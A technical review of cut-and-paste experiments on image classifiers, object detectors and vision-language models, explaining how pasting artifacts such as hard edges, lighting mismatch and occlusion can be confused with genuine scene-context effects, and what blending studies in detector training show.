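# Compositing artifacts and genuine context effects in tests of how much image recognition relies on the scene

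## What a cut-and-paste test changes besides the scene

Cut-and-paste tests examine how much an image-recognition model depends on the scene around an object. The experimenter cuts an object out of one photograph, pastes it into another and checks whether the model still recognises it. A failure may mean that the model needed the original scene, but pasting changes a good deal more than the scene, and those other changes may have caused the failure.

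These tests use two kinds of model. An image classifier takes a whole picture and returns a score for every label on a fixed list (1,000 labels for ImageNet, the photograph collection behind much of this research). Its answer is the label with the highest score, and its accuracy is the share of pictures it gets right. An object detector locates objects as well as naming them, and it returns a list of detections. *The Elephant in the Room* (Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos, 2018) describes each detection as a bounding box, a score and a category. A detector can therefore fail in more ways than a classifier, because it can miss the pasted object, mislabel it, or stop detecting another object in the picture.

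### Why models use the scene

Here, context means everything in an image other than the object the model has to recognise, including the background, the other objects, and the place and size one would expect the object to have. Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues (2025) use a broader definition in *Context in object detection*, which includes non-visual facts such as the time. A model relies on context to the extent that its answer would change if the context changed and the object stayed exactly the same.

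Relying on the scene makes sense for typical photographs. Jamali and colleagues give the example of a keyboard in a poor-quality picture, which is hard to identify alone but easy to identify with a monitor behind it and a mouse beside it. Classifiers learn this reliance because training adjusts them to make fewer errors, and any correlation that carries over to new pictures helps, as Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) point out in *Noise or Signal*. If most photographs of cows show grass, then grass is evidence for "cow". This can cause errors when a cow is standing on a beach, because the sand is evidence for something else.

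Models use a lot of information from scenes. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) erased the main object from ImageNet photographs and ran six classifiers on what was left. The classifiers still named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 labels. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one. In the opposite test, they kept the object and replaced the scene with plain black, plain white or noise, and accuracy dropped by about 12 to 16 percentage points. This drop is harder to interpret than it looks because an object on a black field is also a cut-out with a hard edge.

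### Making a composite

A composite is an image made by pasting an object cut from one picture into another. To make one, the experimenter starts with a mask, a map of which pixels belong to the object. People can draw the mask by hand, or an algorithm can estimate it; Xiao and colleagues used an algorithm called GrabCut. The experimenter then copies the marked pixels and pastes them somewhere in the second photograph at a chosen size.

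Often the second photograph contains an object of its own, which has to go. Bersch and colleagues removed it by inpainting, which means filling a masked region with newly generated content. Xiao and colleagues took the largest rectangular strip of background that the object didn't touch and tiled the picture with it to cover the hole. They avoided learned inpainting on purpose: a model asked to repair a flower may have learned that the likeliest thing to put there is an insect. (Editing software can also leave traces where nobody asked for a change. The way to measure those is a no-op edit, which runs an image through the editor while requesting no change at all.)

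Some cut-and-paste procedures blend the object into its new background, and others don't. Rosenfeld and colleagues copied every pixel inside the mask and left all the others unchanged, which produces a hard edge. *Simple Copy-Paste is a Strong Data Augmentation Method for Instance Segmentation* (2020) describes alpha blending, which softens the edge by mixing object and background pixels along the border.

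Bersch and colleagues scale the pasted object so that its longer dimension is 50–60% of the background's, then keep each side between 100 pixels and half the background, which can squash the object slightly. They place it at random, at least 5% in from the borders. They also vary brightness by up to 10% and colour saturation by up to 5%, and tilt 30% of objects by up to 10 degrees. None of these steps considers what the scene contains, so a dog may well appear in the sky.

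### What the paste alters

A compositing artifact is a trace left by the pasting itself. *Making Images Real Again* (Niu, Cong and colleagues, 2021), a survey of software that makes composites look real, has the fullest catalogue of these artifacts. The table draws mostly on that list.

| What changes | What goes wrong | Artifact or context? |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | A rough mask leaves a jagged outline or a coloured fringe | Artifact |
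| Light and colour | An object photographed by day lands in a night scene | Artifact |
| Sharpness and noise | The two photographs differ in resolution, blur or grain | Artifact |
| Shadow and reflection | The object casts no shadow on its new surroundings | Artifact |
| Leftover background | A loose mask brings a strip of the old scene along | Artifact |
| Contact with the ground | The object hangs in the air | Arguable |
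| Size | The object is too large or too small for the scene | Arguable |
| Position | The object sits where such things never sit | Arguable |
| Covered objects | The paste hides part of what the new scene contained | Arguable |

In clear cases, a fair way to identify a compositing artifact is to ask whether a real photograph of the object in that scene would show the same thing. A real cow on a beach has a shadow and no fringe of green pixels around its legs. The leftover green fringe is unusual because it can help the model by providing weak evidence for "cow".

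The arguable cases arise because an object's size or position can break the rules of a scene, just as its presence can. Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, proposed that five relations tie an object to its setting: it rests on something, it blocks the view of what is behind it, it is likely to appear in that kind of scene, it has a usual position there, and it has a familiar size relative to other things. They showed people scenes for 150 milliseconds and asked whether a named object was present at a marked spot. People were slower and less accurate when the object violated one of these relations, except when the background seemed to pass through the object. Putting a fire hydrant on top of a mailbox in a street hurt performance as much as putting one in a kitchen. The encyclopedia entry *Scene Perception* (Võ, 2026) calls the learned rules about which objects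 belong where "scene grammar".

Researchers can therefore classify the same oddity as either an artifact or a violation of context. In *When Pigs Fly*, Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021) criticise cut-and-paste images for artifacts in lighting, boundaries, and "sizes and positions". Their own computer-rendered images include floating mugs and enlarged mugs as deliberate violations of context. This is consistent, because a wrong size is an artifact only if the experimenters didn't choose it, but you can't tell whether they did from a single picture. Niu and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with unlikely scenes in general, noting that a car in the water looks like a mistake unless it is sinking after an accident.

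An object's size is also a clue to what it is. Xiao and colleagues sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes and trained a classifier only on objects against black. They then tested it on backgrounds with the object's box removed. It scored about 23%, against 11% for guessing, though it had learned nothing about backgrounds. Their explanation is that the dimensions of the missing box hinted at the class. Rescaling every object to half the frame removes that clue, whatever the new scene.

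Covering up objects in the scene matters most when testing detectors. If the pasted object hides a cup, a detector that no longer reports the cup has made no mistake. The cup may also have helped the detector recognize something else in the room. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that a pasted elephant disrupted the detectors they tested, and they listed covering, abrupt edges and reliance on context together as possible causes.

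### Splitting the drop in two

The standard remedy is to make two sets of composites. A matched composite puts the object into a different scene of a kind in which it normally appears (a cow in another pasture). A mismatched composite puts it into a scene of a kind in which it doesn't, or into one picked at random. Both kinds have been through the same scissors. Writing *A* for accuracy:

*A*(original) − *A*(mismatched) = [*A*(original) − *A*(matched)] + [*A*(matched) − *A*(mismatched)]

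The first bracket is the compositing drop and the second is the background gap. Xiao and colleagues introduced the gap as "BG-Gap". They compared mismatched composites with matched ones instead of originals because their composites may contain rough edges and small traces of the old background. In an invented example, a model scores 95% on originals, 80% on matched composites and 70% on mismatched ones. The total drop is 25 points, made up of a 15-point compositing drop and a 10-point background gap. Someone who had only the first and last figures might attribute all 25 points to the scene.

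The equation is only arithmetic and can't be false. What the brackets mean is another question. The quantity of interest is the context effect, the change in recognition caused by which scene surrounds the object, with everything else held equal. Let *A*(scene, *d*) stand for accuracy when the artifacts have severity *d*, with *d* = 0 for an image free of them. Then:

context effect = *A*(matched, 0) − *A*(mismatched, 0)

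background gap = *A*(matched, *d*₁) − *A*(mismatched, *d*₂)

These are equal if the artifacts are equally severe in both kinds of composite, so that *d*₁ = *d*₂. This condition can easily fail. A polar bear cut out of a snowfield with a loose mask keeps a white fringe, which nearly vanishes on other snow but is obvious on grass. Matched scenes tend to share the object's original light and colours, so the mismatched composites probably look worse, and the accuracy gap then includes some effect of the artifacts. The leftover strip of background can also narrow the gap. In a matched composite it repeats what the new scene already indicates, but in a mismatched one it may be the only hint of the right scene and so raise accuracy. Bersch and colleagues test whether artifacts in their own composites vary with the degree of mismatch.

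Besides being equally severe, the artifacts must not change how heavily the model weighs the scene. More exactly, the difference between matched and mismatched accuracy must be the same at severity *d* as at zero.

Treating the drop in accuracy from original images to matched composites as pure artifact also assumes that the matched scene informs the model as well as the original did, which is doubtful. The replacement backgrounds in Xiao and colleagues' composites have tiled-over holes, and "same class" there means one of nine broad groups. The bird group pools 52 ImageNet classes, so a woodland bird may get a seabird's ocean and still count as matched. An original photograph also has details that link the object to its scene, and a substitute background loses them. Niu and colleagues note, for example, that a car on snowy ground may have snow on it. And if the recipe places objects at random,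 the matched composites contain floating cows and enormous beetles. These are violations of context by the definition above, but their effect is counted in the first bracket because they occur in both sets of composites. Bersch and colleagues warn against treating the equivalent difference in their data, between original images and their best-matched composites, as part of the decline that mismatch causes, since it may include effects of scaling, insertion and leftover artifacts.

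### When a damaged object makes the scene count for more

The condition about weighing the scene is the hardest to defend. If pasting degrades the object, the model gets less information from it, and the background may decide the answer more often. The background gap would then reflect a real effect of the scene, but it would overstate how much the scene matters for unaltered objects.

Context matters more when the object is hard to see. Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, compared recognition from the full photograph with recognition from the object's bounding box alone. The full photograph multiplied the accuracy of their context-using network by 2.5 for the smallest objects (16 to 32 pixels) and by 1.05 for the largest (224 to 288 pixels). For people, the ratios were 4.7 and 1.1. A low starting accuracy makes a ratio look larger, but the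 gain for small objects is also larger in percentage points. Without context, people recognized 14% of the smallest objects and 67% of the largest, so the full photograph added roughly 52 points and 7 points respectively. These objects were hard to see because they were small, which isn't quite the same as being badly pasted.

In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) asked vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text, to name the object in a marked region. They added noise either to that region or to its surroundings. In the one model they examined in depth, noise on the object shifted the correct answers towards words related to the scene. Noise on the surroundings helped most when the object didn't belong in the scene.

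This can happen without any change in the model's strategy. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) gave vision-language models a passage and an image that supported different answers, then corrupted one or both. They predicted each model's preferences by adding its prior leaning to the evidence from the text and the image, with a fixed weight for each source. This sum explained 80–86% of the variance in three of the four models and 69% in the fourth. Corrupting one source shifted the decision to the other, though both weights stayed the same. Applying this rule to object and background is only an analogy, since the conflict tested was between text and image, but it shows how degrading the object could make a model follow the background more without giving the background more weight.

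Suppose an intact object contributes +3 towards the right answer, a matched scene +2 and a mismatched scene −2, and the model is right whenever the total is positive. With the object intact, the model is right in both scenes (5 and 1), so there is no accuracy gap between them for this image. If a bad edge halves the object's contribution to 1.5, the model is still right in the matched scene (3.5) but wrong in the mismatched one (−0.5). This creates a gap even though the scenes contribute the same amounts as before. The gap remains even if the damage reduces the object's contribution to zero, because the scene alone then determines the answer, which is right in the matched scene (2) and wrong in the mismatched one (−2).

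Artifacts can also have effects that this sum leaves out. Merlo and colleagues found that models scored slightly higher on photographs in which an editor had replaced an object with a new one of the same category than on the untouched originals. One explanation they offer is that the editing made the object stand out. If so, an artifact would weaken the scene's influence. An artifact may even change how the model classifies the scene itself. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) reports this in a single image, a picture of a web from which inpainting had removed the spider. The classifier correctly labelled the background patches "spider web". When the researchers added an occlusion mask and changed nothing else, it labelled the same patches "garden spider", although there was no spider under the mask.

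## Pasting objects into arbitrary photographs

Rosenfeld and colleagues took photographs from COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes with outlined and labelled objects of 80 kinds, and pasted in objects from other COCO photographs. The detectors they tested had also been trained on COCO, so their training data included elephants and living rooms, but not elephants in living rooms or elephants with unnaturally sharp outlines. Errors on the edited images could therefore come from the unusual scene, the pasted edges, or both.

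### One cut-out in a thousand positions

For each test, they picked two photographs at random from the validation set (pictures held back from training) and used an object's mask to copy it from one into the other, with no blending. They then moved the object across the second photograph in 10-pixel steps, which typically produced about a thousand composites. They skipped objects that were too large to move far or so small that they could be identified only from their surroundings.

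Pasting caused three kinds of error, all of which appear in the living room image. The detector missed the elephant in many positions and labelled it a chair in one. The paste also changed the detection of other objects, including some it didn't overlap. The detector no longer found a cup and a book, and it relabelled a chair as a couch.

Randomly drawn pairs gave equally odd results. When a keyboard was pasted onto a table of hot dogs, the strongest of the five detectors found the keyboard but labelled a partly covered hot dog as both a sandwich and a doughnut. With the keyboard elsewhere, the same detector reported a couch under the table. Google's text reader read the same sign as "dog bi" or "La Cop", depending on where a distant keyboard was placed. However, Rosenfeld and colleagues took the detection examples from the top of a ranking of composites by how many new categories the paste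 had caused the detector to report, so their galleries show bad positions rather than typical ones.

Sliding a cut-out across a photograph has an advantage over pasting it once, because the cut-out is identical everywhere and its outline can't by itself explain why a detector finds it in one spot and misses it in the next. But moving the elephant changes several other things at once, including what it covers, how strongly its edge contrasts with the wall behind it, and whether an elephant could stand there.

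### How often the paste disturbed other objects

To measure the disturbance to other objects, the researchers used 29 images and a finer step of 5 pixels. They paired each detection in the original photograph with one of the same category in the composite, choosing the pairs that gave the greatest total overlap between boxes. An overlap of 1 means that two boxes coincide. The score for a placement is:

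*S* = (sum of the overlaps of all pairs) / max(*n*₁ − 1, *n*₀)

Here *n*₀ is the number of detections before the paste and *n*₁ the number after it. Subtracting 1 keeps the detection of the pasted object from lowering the score. Suppose a detector finds four objects before the paste and, after it, finds the pasted object and three of the original four objects, which have overlaps of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. The score is then 2.7/4, or about 0.68.

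In the paper's text, a placement counts as affected if its score falls below a threshold, τ, but the caption of the results table defines τ as the smallest overlap at which two boxes count as a match. At τ = 0.5, the placement in the example would not count as affected under the text's definition, although an object has vanished, but it presumably would under the caption's. The percentages below could therefore describe either fairly severe disruption or the loss of a single object.

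| Share of placements affected | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.7 | τ = 0.95 | τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All placements | 10.3% | 20.6% | 31.3% | 53.7% | 75.6% |
| All placements, ignoring category labels | 6.6% | 15.9% | 25.7% | 52.6% | 75.5% |
| Paste covers at most 20% of any detected object | 3.1% | 6.7% | 8.2% | 22.6% | 51.3% |
| Paste covers no detected object | 2.4% | 4.5% | 4.95% | 9% | 22.4% |

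At an overlap threshold of 0.5, about one placement in five disturbed the other detections, and 4.5% did so when the pasted object covered none of them. Ignoring labels removes less than a quarter of this disturbance, so most of it came from boxes that disappeared, appeared or moved. The figures at 0.99 (75.6% and 22.4%) are much less alarming than they look, because even a tiny shift can count as a disturbance. If overlap is shared area divided by combined area, as is usual, moving a 100-pixel-wide box sideways by one pixel lowers its overlap to 0.98.

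The 16-point difference between 20.6 and 4.5 may not be due to covering alone. Placements that cover nothing tend to be farther from the other objects, and distance itself may matter. The first row also counts the loss of objects that the paste hid completely.

The score in this table deliberately leaves out the pasted elephant, so the paper gives no rate at which detectors missed or mislabelled it. The evidence for those two failures is a set of pictures. The elephant is also part of the cup's context, and a real elephant in the room might have disturbed the cup's detection too. We can't tell from the 4.5% whether the elephant or its cut edges were responsible. Pasting a grey blob with the same outline would have been a useful comparison.

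### Copying an object within its own picture

Rosenfeld and colleagues accept that it is arguably unfair to expect a network to handle two categories that never appeared together in its training images, and they tested the opposite extreme by copying an object to another place in the same photograph. Networks still failed, labelling the foot of a copied cow a "remote" when it was near a television, and the base of a partly hidden plant a handbag or a cup when a person's hand was nearby.

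The failures therefore don't require unfamiliar pairs of categories. Copying within one picture also removes most differences in resolution and grain, because everything comes from the same camera. Hard edges, occlusion and strange positions remain. The "remote" label looks like an effect of context, since a small shape near a television is more likely to be a remote than a hoof, but the detector would first have to miss the rest of the cow.

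The test covered four pictures and one detector, and the paper reports no counts for it. Comparing the failure rates for native and foreign objects under the same procedure would show how much the unfamiliar combinations add to the failures.

### The cat and the zebra

The other internal probe concerns a single mistake, in which YOLOv3, a fast detector of the time, labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. The researchers first blacked out everything outside the detection's bounding box, and the label stayed "zebra". They then blacked out everything inside the box except the cat, and the label became "cat". Finally, they put random noise in the area outside the box, and the label became "dog".

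So pixels that didn't belong to the cat, both inside and outside its box, could change the label the detector gave it. The researchers call this effect "feature interference." Many detectors classify an object from features pooled over a rectangle, and a rectangle around a cat includes many pixels that aren't part of the cat. Each feature also depends on a patch of the image that can extend well beyond the rectangle.

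The correctly labelled cat had a hard edge against solid black on all sides, so a hard edge alone wasn't enough to cause an error in this picture. Random noise contains no information about where dogs or cats live, so the change to "dog" can't have come from a learned association between an animal and a scene, even though the surroundings caused it. A detector can be sensitive to an object's surroundings without using them as sensible evidence about the object, and a drop in accuracy doesn't show whether it is using them that way. This result comes from one image and one detector, and blacking out pixels is itself a severe edit.

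### Which causes the evidence can separate

Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that feature interference may cause most of the effects they saw. The possible causes they list also include occlusion, abrupt edges, unlikely combinations of objects, pooling, and the step in which detectors discard overlapping boxes. Their data separate few of these causes, but later experiments help separate some of them.

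When a pasted object changes what a detector finds elsewhere in a photograph, the easiest explanations to exclude are that it covers another object or is unlikely to appear with the others. Wang and Su (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, built a program that inserts an object of a category already in the photograph, scales it to the average size of that category's objects there, and places it without overlapping any existing object. They tested commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft along with four downloadable models, and ignored detections of the inserted object. Of 292,206 composites, 38,345 (13.1%) changed the remaining detections. They checked about 800 images by hand and found only missed objects and detections of nonexistent ones, with no swapped labels.

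The program searched for positions that caused errors, so the 13.1% is not the rate for an arbitrary paste. It put objects close to existing ones and, after each failure, tried more positions starting from that one. In a pilot with a bird pasted into 50 photographs, Wang and Su compared random placement with placement near an existing object, again without overlap. Random placement caused 1,454 errors in 14,850 composites, and nearby placement caused 2,529 in the same number. Placing an object close to another therefore increases errors even when it covers nothing. Mixing of features would produce this pattern, but a sharp edge next to the object might too.

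Pooling is a more awkward problem for the sliding experiment. Networks shrink their internal maps of an image, often by keeping only the largest value in each small block. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) illustrates how a small shift in the input can then change the result. Keeping the larger value of each pair in the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 gives 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the signal by one place first, to 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, gives 1, 1, 1, 1.

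Detectors show this instability even when nothing is pasted into the scene. In *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, Manfredi and Wang (2020) set whole COCO photographs on a black canvas and shifted them by at most one pixel. For each photograph, they picked the shifts that most raised and most lowered the detector's overall average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that accounts for both missed objects and false detections. The gap between the best and worst scores was 5.1 points for RetinaNet, 6.4 for Faster R-CNN and 8.1 for CenterNet. One animal's label switched between "elephant" and "cow". Blurring the internal feature maps before shrinking them reduced the gap by about 30% in the two detectors retrained that way.

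Those gaps are extremes, because the shifts were hand-picked for each photograph. Still, if a one-pixel shift can change the label of an elephant in an unedited photograph to "cow", then a pasted elephant's label changing to "chair" after it moves 10 pixels isn't good evidence that the living room or the elephant's pasted edges caused the change.

The way detectors discard overlapping boxes is a plausible explanation for effects at a distance, though it has trouble with the last row of the table. Many detectors propose several boxes for each object, keep the one with the highest score and suppress those that overlap it heavily. If the paste covers object A, the box for A may vanish. A box for object B that the box for A had been suppressing then survives and may suppress another box in turn, and the change can spread this way to a far corner of the picture. In the last row, the paste covers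 no detected object, so it can't start the chain in this way.

Distant effects also occur in detectors that skip this step. DETR, a transformer-based detector, does without it, as *Transformers in Vision* (2021) explains. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020), which introduced DETR, describes a self-attention mechanism that processes information from the whole image. *Butterfly Effect Attack* (2022) altered pixels on one side of a picture and changed detections on the untouched side, in one case producing a false detection of a person. DETR needed smaller alterations than YOLO did. An algorithm searched for these alterations, so they show what is possible but give little evidence of how often an ordinary paste would do the same.

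Unnatural edges remain the least tested possible cause of failure. The 2018 experiments did not include a blended version of the same pastes, so it is impossible to tell how much of any failure the edges caused.

### Detectors and vision-language models since then

All five detectors in the 2018 paper are now outdated. The closest repetition on current detectors is probably *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026). It moved one object to another place in its own COCO photograph, by up to 40% of the image's size, and filled the hole with an inpainting network. It excluded images where the moved object would overlap another labelled object. The test therefore resembles same-image copying, except that it leaves no duplicate, covers no other labelled object, and uses 1,355 photographs instead of four.

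On average, the five detectors missed the moved object 16.4% more often in relative terms, so a detector that had missed 10 objects in 100 would now miss between 11 and 12. Faster R-CNN, the oldest design, had the largest increase (40.7%). The miss rate of YOLO26, which doesn't use box suppression, barely changed (−0.2%).

YOLO26's results are the clearest sign that effects on other objects persist. It missed the moved object no more often than before, but its misses over all the labelled objects in these photographs rose by 2.5%, so the extra misses must have come from objects that stayed where they were. The effect is small, and either the filled hole or the moved object could have caused it, but neither covering nor suppression can explain it.

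Wu, Guan and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on vision-language models, though these are also dated. In *AutoHallusion*, they stitched objects into scenes without blending and asked GPT-4V whether the object was there. They did this to avoid artifacts from an image generator, and they concede that the results look obviously edited. Usefully, they kept the stitching the same and varied how well the object suited the scene. GPT-4V answered wrongly in 62.0% of cases with deliberately odd objects, 50.5% with random ones and 27.5% with fitting ones.

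The crude stitching can't easily explain that 34.5-point spread. But the three conditions used different objects, and some may be harder to see. Size mattered about as much as fit. With odd objects, the error rate fell from 78.5% to 43.5% as the pasted picture grew from 100 to 400 pixels a side. Even fitting objects had a 27.5% error rate, so many errors may have causes other than an unsuitable scene. This comparison, which keeps the scene fixed and changes the object, roughly resembles the matched composite.

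Newer tests of these models mostly use generated out-of-place objects instead of pasted ones. Merlo and colleagues had six models, including Qwen2.5-VL, name objects that an editor had painted into photographs. Accuracy was about 0.8 when the new object was in the same category as the one it replaced, 0.5 when it was a different object closely related to the scene, and 0.4 when it was loosely related or unrelated. Accuracy fell most between the first two conditions, where the object still suited the scene, perhaps because the replacements were harder to name.

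In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated 124 whole scenes, each containing an object that doesn't usually belong there, and tested models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked whether the object was present, first showing the full scene and then closer views cropped from the same image. Cropping removes surroundings without adding a cut-out's outline, but it also makes the object a larger part of the picture, and either change might improve the answer. Even with the closer views, the much older LLaVA-1.5 still denied that the object was there about 32% of the time in its 7-billion-parameter version and about 22% in its 13-billion version.

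## What training experiments show about paste edges

Researchers who use composites as training data have several times compared plain pastes with blended ones, which the elephant experiments did not do. Pasting produces labelled pictures with little effort, since whoever pastes in a cup already knows where it is. But a detector trained on such pictures may learn to look for pasted edges instead of the cup, and it will then do badly on real photographs, which have no such edges. If changing only the edges in the training pictures changes accuracy on real photographs, the edges must have affected what the detector learned.

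### Ways to hide a seam

Plain or "naive" pasting copies the object's pixels unchanged. Every pixel of the composite follows the rule:

result = α × object + (1 − α) × background

Here α is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside it. Gaussian blurring of the edge is a form of alpha blending in which α falls gradually from 1 to 0. It does not correct differences in light or colour further inside the mask.

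Poisson blending keeps the pixels just outside the mask at the background's values, then fills the inside so that neighbouring pixels differ by as nearly as possible the same amounts as in the object's original photograph. For example, a row of three object pixels might have brightness 20, 30 and 20, with a pixel of brightness 10 on either side in the original photograph. Pasting the three pixels unblended onto a background of brightness 100 gives 100, 20, 30, 20, 100, with a jump of 80 at each edge. Poisson blending gives 100, 110, 120, 110, 100, which removes those jumps and preserves the object's internal pattern but makes a dark object light. *PixPerfect* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in edited photographs, where Poisson blending reduced abrupt seams but often spread unnatural colour.

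Harmonization adjusts the object's lighting to match the background, often with a trained network. *Hybrid Generative-Discriminative Object Placement* (2026) distinguishes it from adding a missing shadow and from choosing a sensible position and size. Harmonization does neither, so a harmonized cow can still appear to float.

### Training on composites alone

Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017), in *Cut, Paste and Learn*, trained a detector to find particular grocery products in kitchens. In this task, called instance detection, finding another brand of the same product counts as a mistake. They pasted product photographs at random positions into indoor scenes for training and tested the detector on real kitchen photographs. Average precision, the 0-to-100 score for detectors, was 65.9 with plain pasting, 68.9 with Gaussian blurring and 58.4 with Poisson blending. Mixing the blending modes raised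 it to 72.4. Adding several versions of each scene that differed only in blending raised it to 73.7, almost 8 points above plain pasting.

Repeating the scenes, the step that holds everything but the blending fixed, accounted for only 1.3 of those points. Most of the gain came from the variety of blending. Good concealment can't be the whole explanation either, because Poisson blending is designed to remove the jump at the edge and did worst when used alone. Dwibedi and colleagues argue that when the edges vary, the detector has to learn what the object looks like. Another of their results fits this. They pasted in extra objects that the detector had to ignore, so that a pasted edge no longer guaranteed a product, and the score rose to 76.2. (The extra objects also made the scenes more cluttered, which may have helped by itself.)

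The scores for individual products make the Gaussian result look less reliable. Pringles rose from 38.7 to 65.7, while seven of the 11 products got slightly worse. Without Pringles, the average gain is 0.6 points instead of 3. Poisson blending cut the score for one brand of rice from 57.7 to 20.7, perhaps because it changed the packet's colours. If so, mixing in Poisson blending also exposes the detector to more variation in colour, and some of the 8 points may be unrelated to edges.

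In *DeePaste*, Kassel and Werman (2021) repeated the grocery experiment and got nearly the same scores. Gaussian blurring improved the results for eight of the 11 products. They also used an inpainting network to repaint a narrow band along each object's outline, which raised the score from 65.2 to 73.7 without recolouring the rest of the object. This is probably the best evidence that the border itself matters in training. The band also covers small errors in the mask, so the repainting removes leftover strips of the old background along with the hard edge.

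In *A High-Resolution Dataset for Instance Detection with Multi-View Instance Capture* (2023), Shen, Zhao and colleagues ran a harder test with 100 objects, many of them small and in cluttered rooms. They compared plain pasting with Gaussian, box and motion blurring. Plain pasting performed worst, the three blurs were nearly equal, and combining all four modes worked best. They didn't use Poisson blending, so its colour changes can't explain their gain.

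| Training composites | 2017 test | 2021 repeat | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pasting | 65.9 | 65.2 | 24.8 |
| Gaussian blurring | 68.9 | 69.8 | 27.1 |
| Poisson blending | 58.4 | 59.2 | not tested |
| Border repainted | not tested | 73.7 | not tested |
| Several modes, same scenes | 73.7 | 73.9 | 29.1 |
| Several modes plus repainting | not tested | 77.8 | not tested |

All three studies trained a Faster R-CNN detector. The scores in the table count a box as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 0.5. Mixing the modes improved the score by 12%, 13% and 18% relative to plain pasting.

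### Putting objects back where they came from

Blending was much less useful for general categories such as birds and boats. In *Modeling Visual Context is Key to Augmenting Object Detection Datasets*, Dvornik, Mairal and Schmid (2018) added randomly placed objects to a training set of 1,464 photographs. No blending method improved on ordinary training, whether or not they also added objects for the model to ignore. Either the edges or the wrong surroundings could have explained this result, so they ran two more experiments on five categories.

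In one experiment, every training example of a category was an object pasted into a random scene, and average precision was 33.9. In the other, the researchers cut out each object, enlarged it by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5, and blended it back over the original. Every object now had paste artifacts but was still in its own scene, and average precision was 51.6. The paper gives 48.7 as the average for ordinary training, but the five category scores printed beside it average 50.7. The improvement from re-blending is therefore about 1 point, not 3, but the artifacts still did no net harm.

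The extended paper, *On the Importance of Visual Context for Data Augmentation in Scene Understanding* (2018), covers all 20 categories and averages results over three runs. Ordinary training scored 58.0, random placement 56.9 and re-blending 59.7. Placing objects where a separate network predicted they were likely to appear scored 64.0.

Re-blending comes close to a matched composite in training, and the 17.7-point gap between 51.6 and 33.9 suggests that surroundings matter far more than edges for this task. But the comparison favours re-blending in several ways. Enlarging the objects adds useful variety, as Dvornik and colleagues acknowledge, and this may have offset some of the harm from artifacts. They also chose the blending method at random for each object, so they weren't testing plain edges. This is roughly the remedy that worked for groceries. An object returned to its own scene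 also has the right lighting already, and any strip of old background around it blends in. The extended version describes a slight colour change to mimic different lighting, but this only partly solves the problem.

The procedure Dvornik and colleagues used for COCO suggests that they hadn't ruled out artifacts. When they trained Mask R-CNN, a detector that also outlines objects, they started with a 50% chance of pasting into each picture and lowered it to zero by the end to reduce the harm from pasting artifacts. Keeping the chance constant brought no improvement over their best ordinary training.

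### When blending makes no difference

*Simple Copy-Paste is a Strong Data Augmentation Method for Instance Segmentation*, a Google study, randomly pasted objects from one photograph into another among COCO's 118,000 training images. Nearly half of the pastes moved objects between indoor and outdoor scenes. One detector's score rose from 48.5 to 50.0 when the pasted images were added to its training, and smoothing the edges of the pasted objects made no difference.

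This result conflicts with Dvornik and colleagues' findings on random placement as well as blending. In their COCO experiment, random placement lowered Mask R-CNN's score from 38.6 to 36.9. The Google team trained until performance stopped improving and resized pictures over a much wider range, from a tenth of their original size to double. Either difference might explain why random pasting helped in one study and hurt in the other.

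Edges mattered so much with groceries and so little here most likely because they predicted the grocery labels better. In the basic grocery composites, every labelled product had a pasted edge and nothing else did, so a detector that looked only for edges would have found every product, though it would still have had to tell them apart. COCO's photographs keep their own labelled objects after the pasting, and such a detector would miss those. The COCO masks were probably cleaner too, because people had outlined the objects, while a network estimated the grocery masks. This explanation doesn't fully account for the re-blending experiment, in which every object had been pasted and the detector still did well. Perhaps the intact scenes and varied blending made the edges less useful there.

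The size of the model may also matter. *Optimizing Data Augmentation for Real-Time Small UAV Detection* (2026) reports that a very small model for detecting drones overfitted to artificial edges even after adjustments to brightness and placement. Blurring the edges can make results worse when the objects are small. *Data Augmentation For Small Object using Fast AutoAugment* (2025) cites an earlier study in which Gaussian blurring of the edges lowered performance and the objects still looked unnatural. Performance may have dropped because a blur a few pixels wide removes a much larger share of a tiny object than of a large one.

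### Harmonization in recent training sets

Recent work uses stronger tools but rarely isolates their effect. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Object Compositions for Scalable and Accurate Learning*, built training scenes from generated objects. They warn that models can rely on the sharp edges of plain pastes instead of learning what the objects are. To prevent this, they used IC-Light, a diffusion-based image generator, to fill in a background and relight the whole picture. It sometimes distorted small objects or changed their colours, turning blue things red, so they mixed the original objects back in, more strongly for small ones, and softened the outlines. Average precision rose from 36.3 to 38.6.

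Partly undoing the harmonization therefore improved the training data. Both scores come from harmonized pictures, so they don't measure how much harmonization improved on plain pasting. The result also shows a risk in harmonizing composites to study context, because removing the mismatch can damage the object, and that damage may look like an effect of the scene.

In *Semantically-Guided Domain Randomization for Industrial Object Detection in Low-Image-Budget Regimes*, Araya-Martinez, Mohan and Lambrecht (2026) pasted computer-rendered car parts onto generated backgrounds. They name Poisson blending and learned harmonization as possible fixes for mismatched edges and colours, but leave testing them to future work.

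### Learned edges and unfamiliar ones

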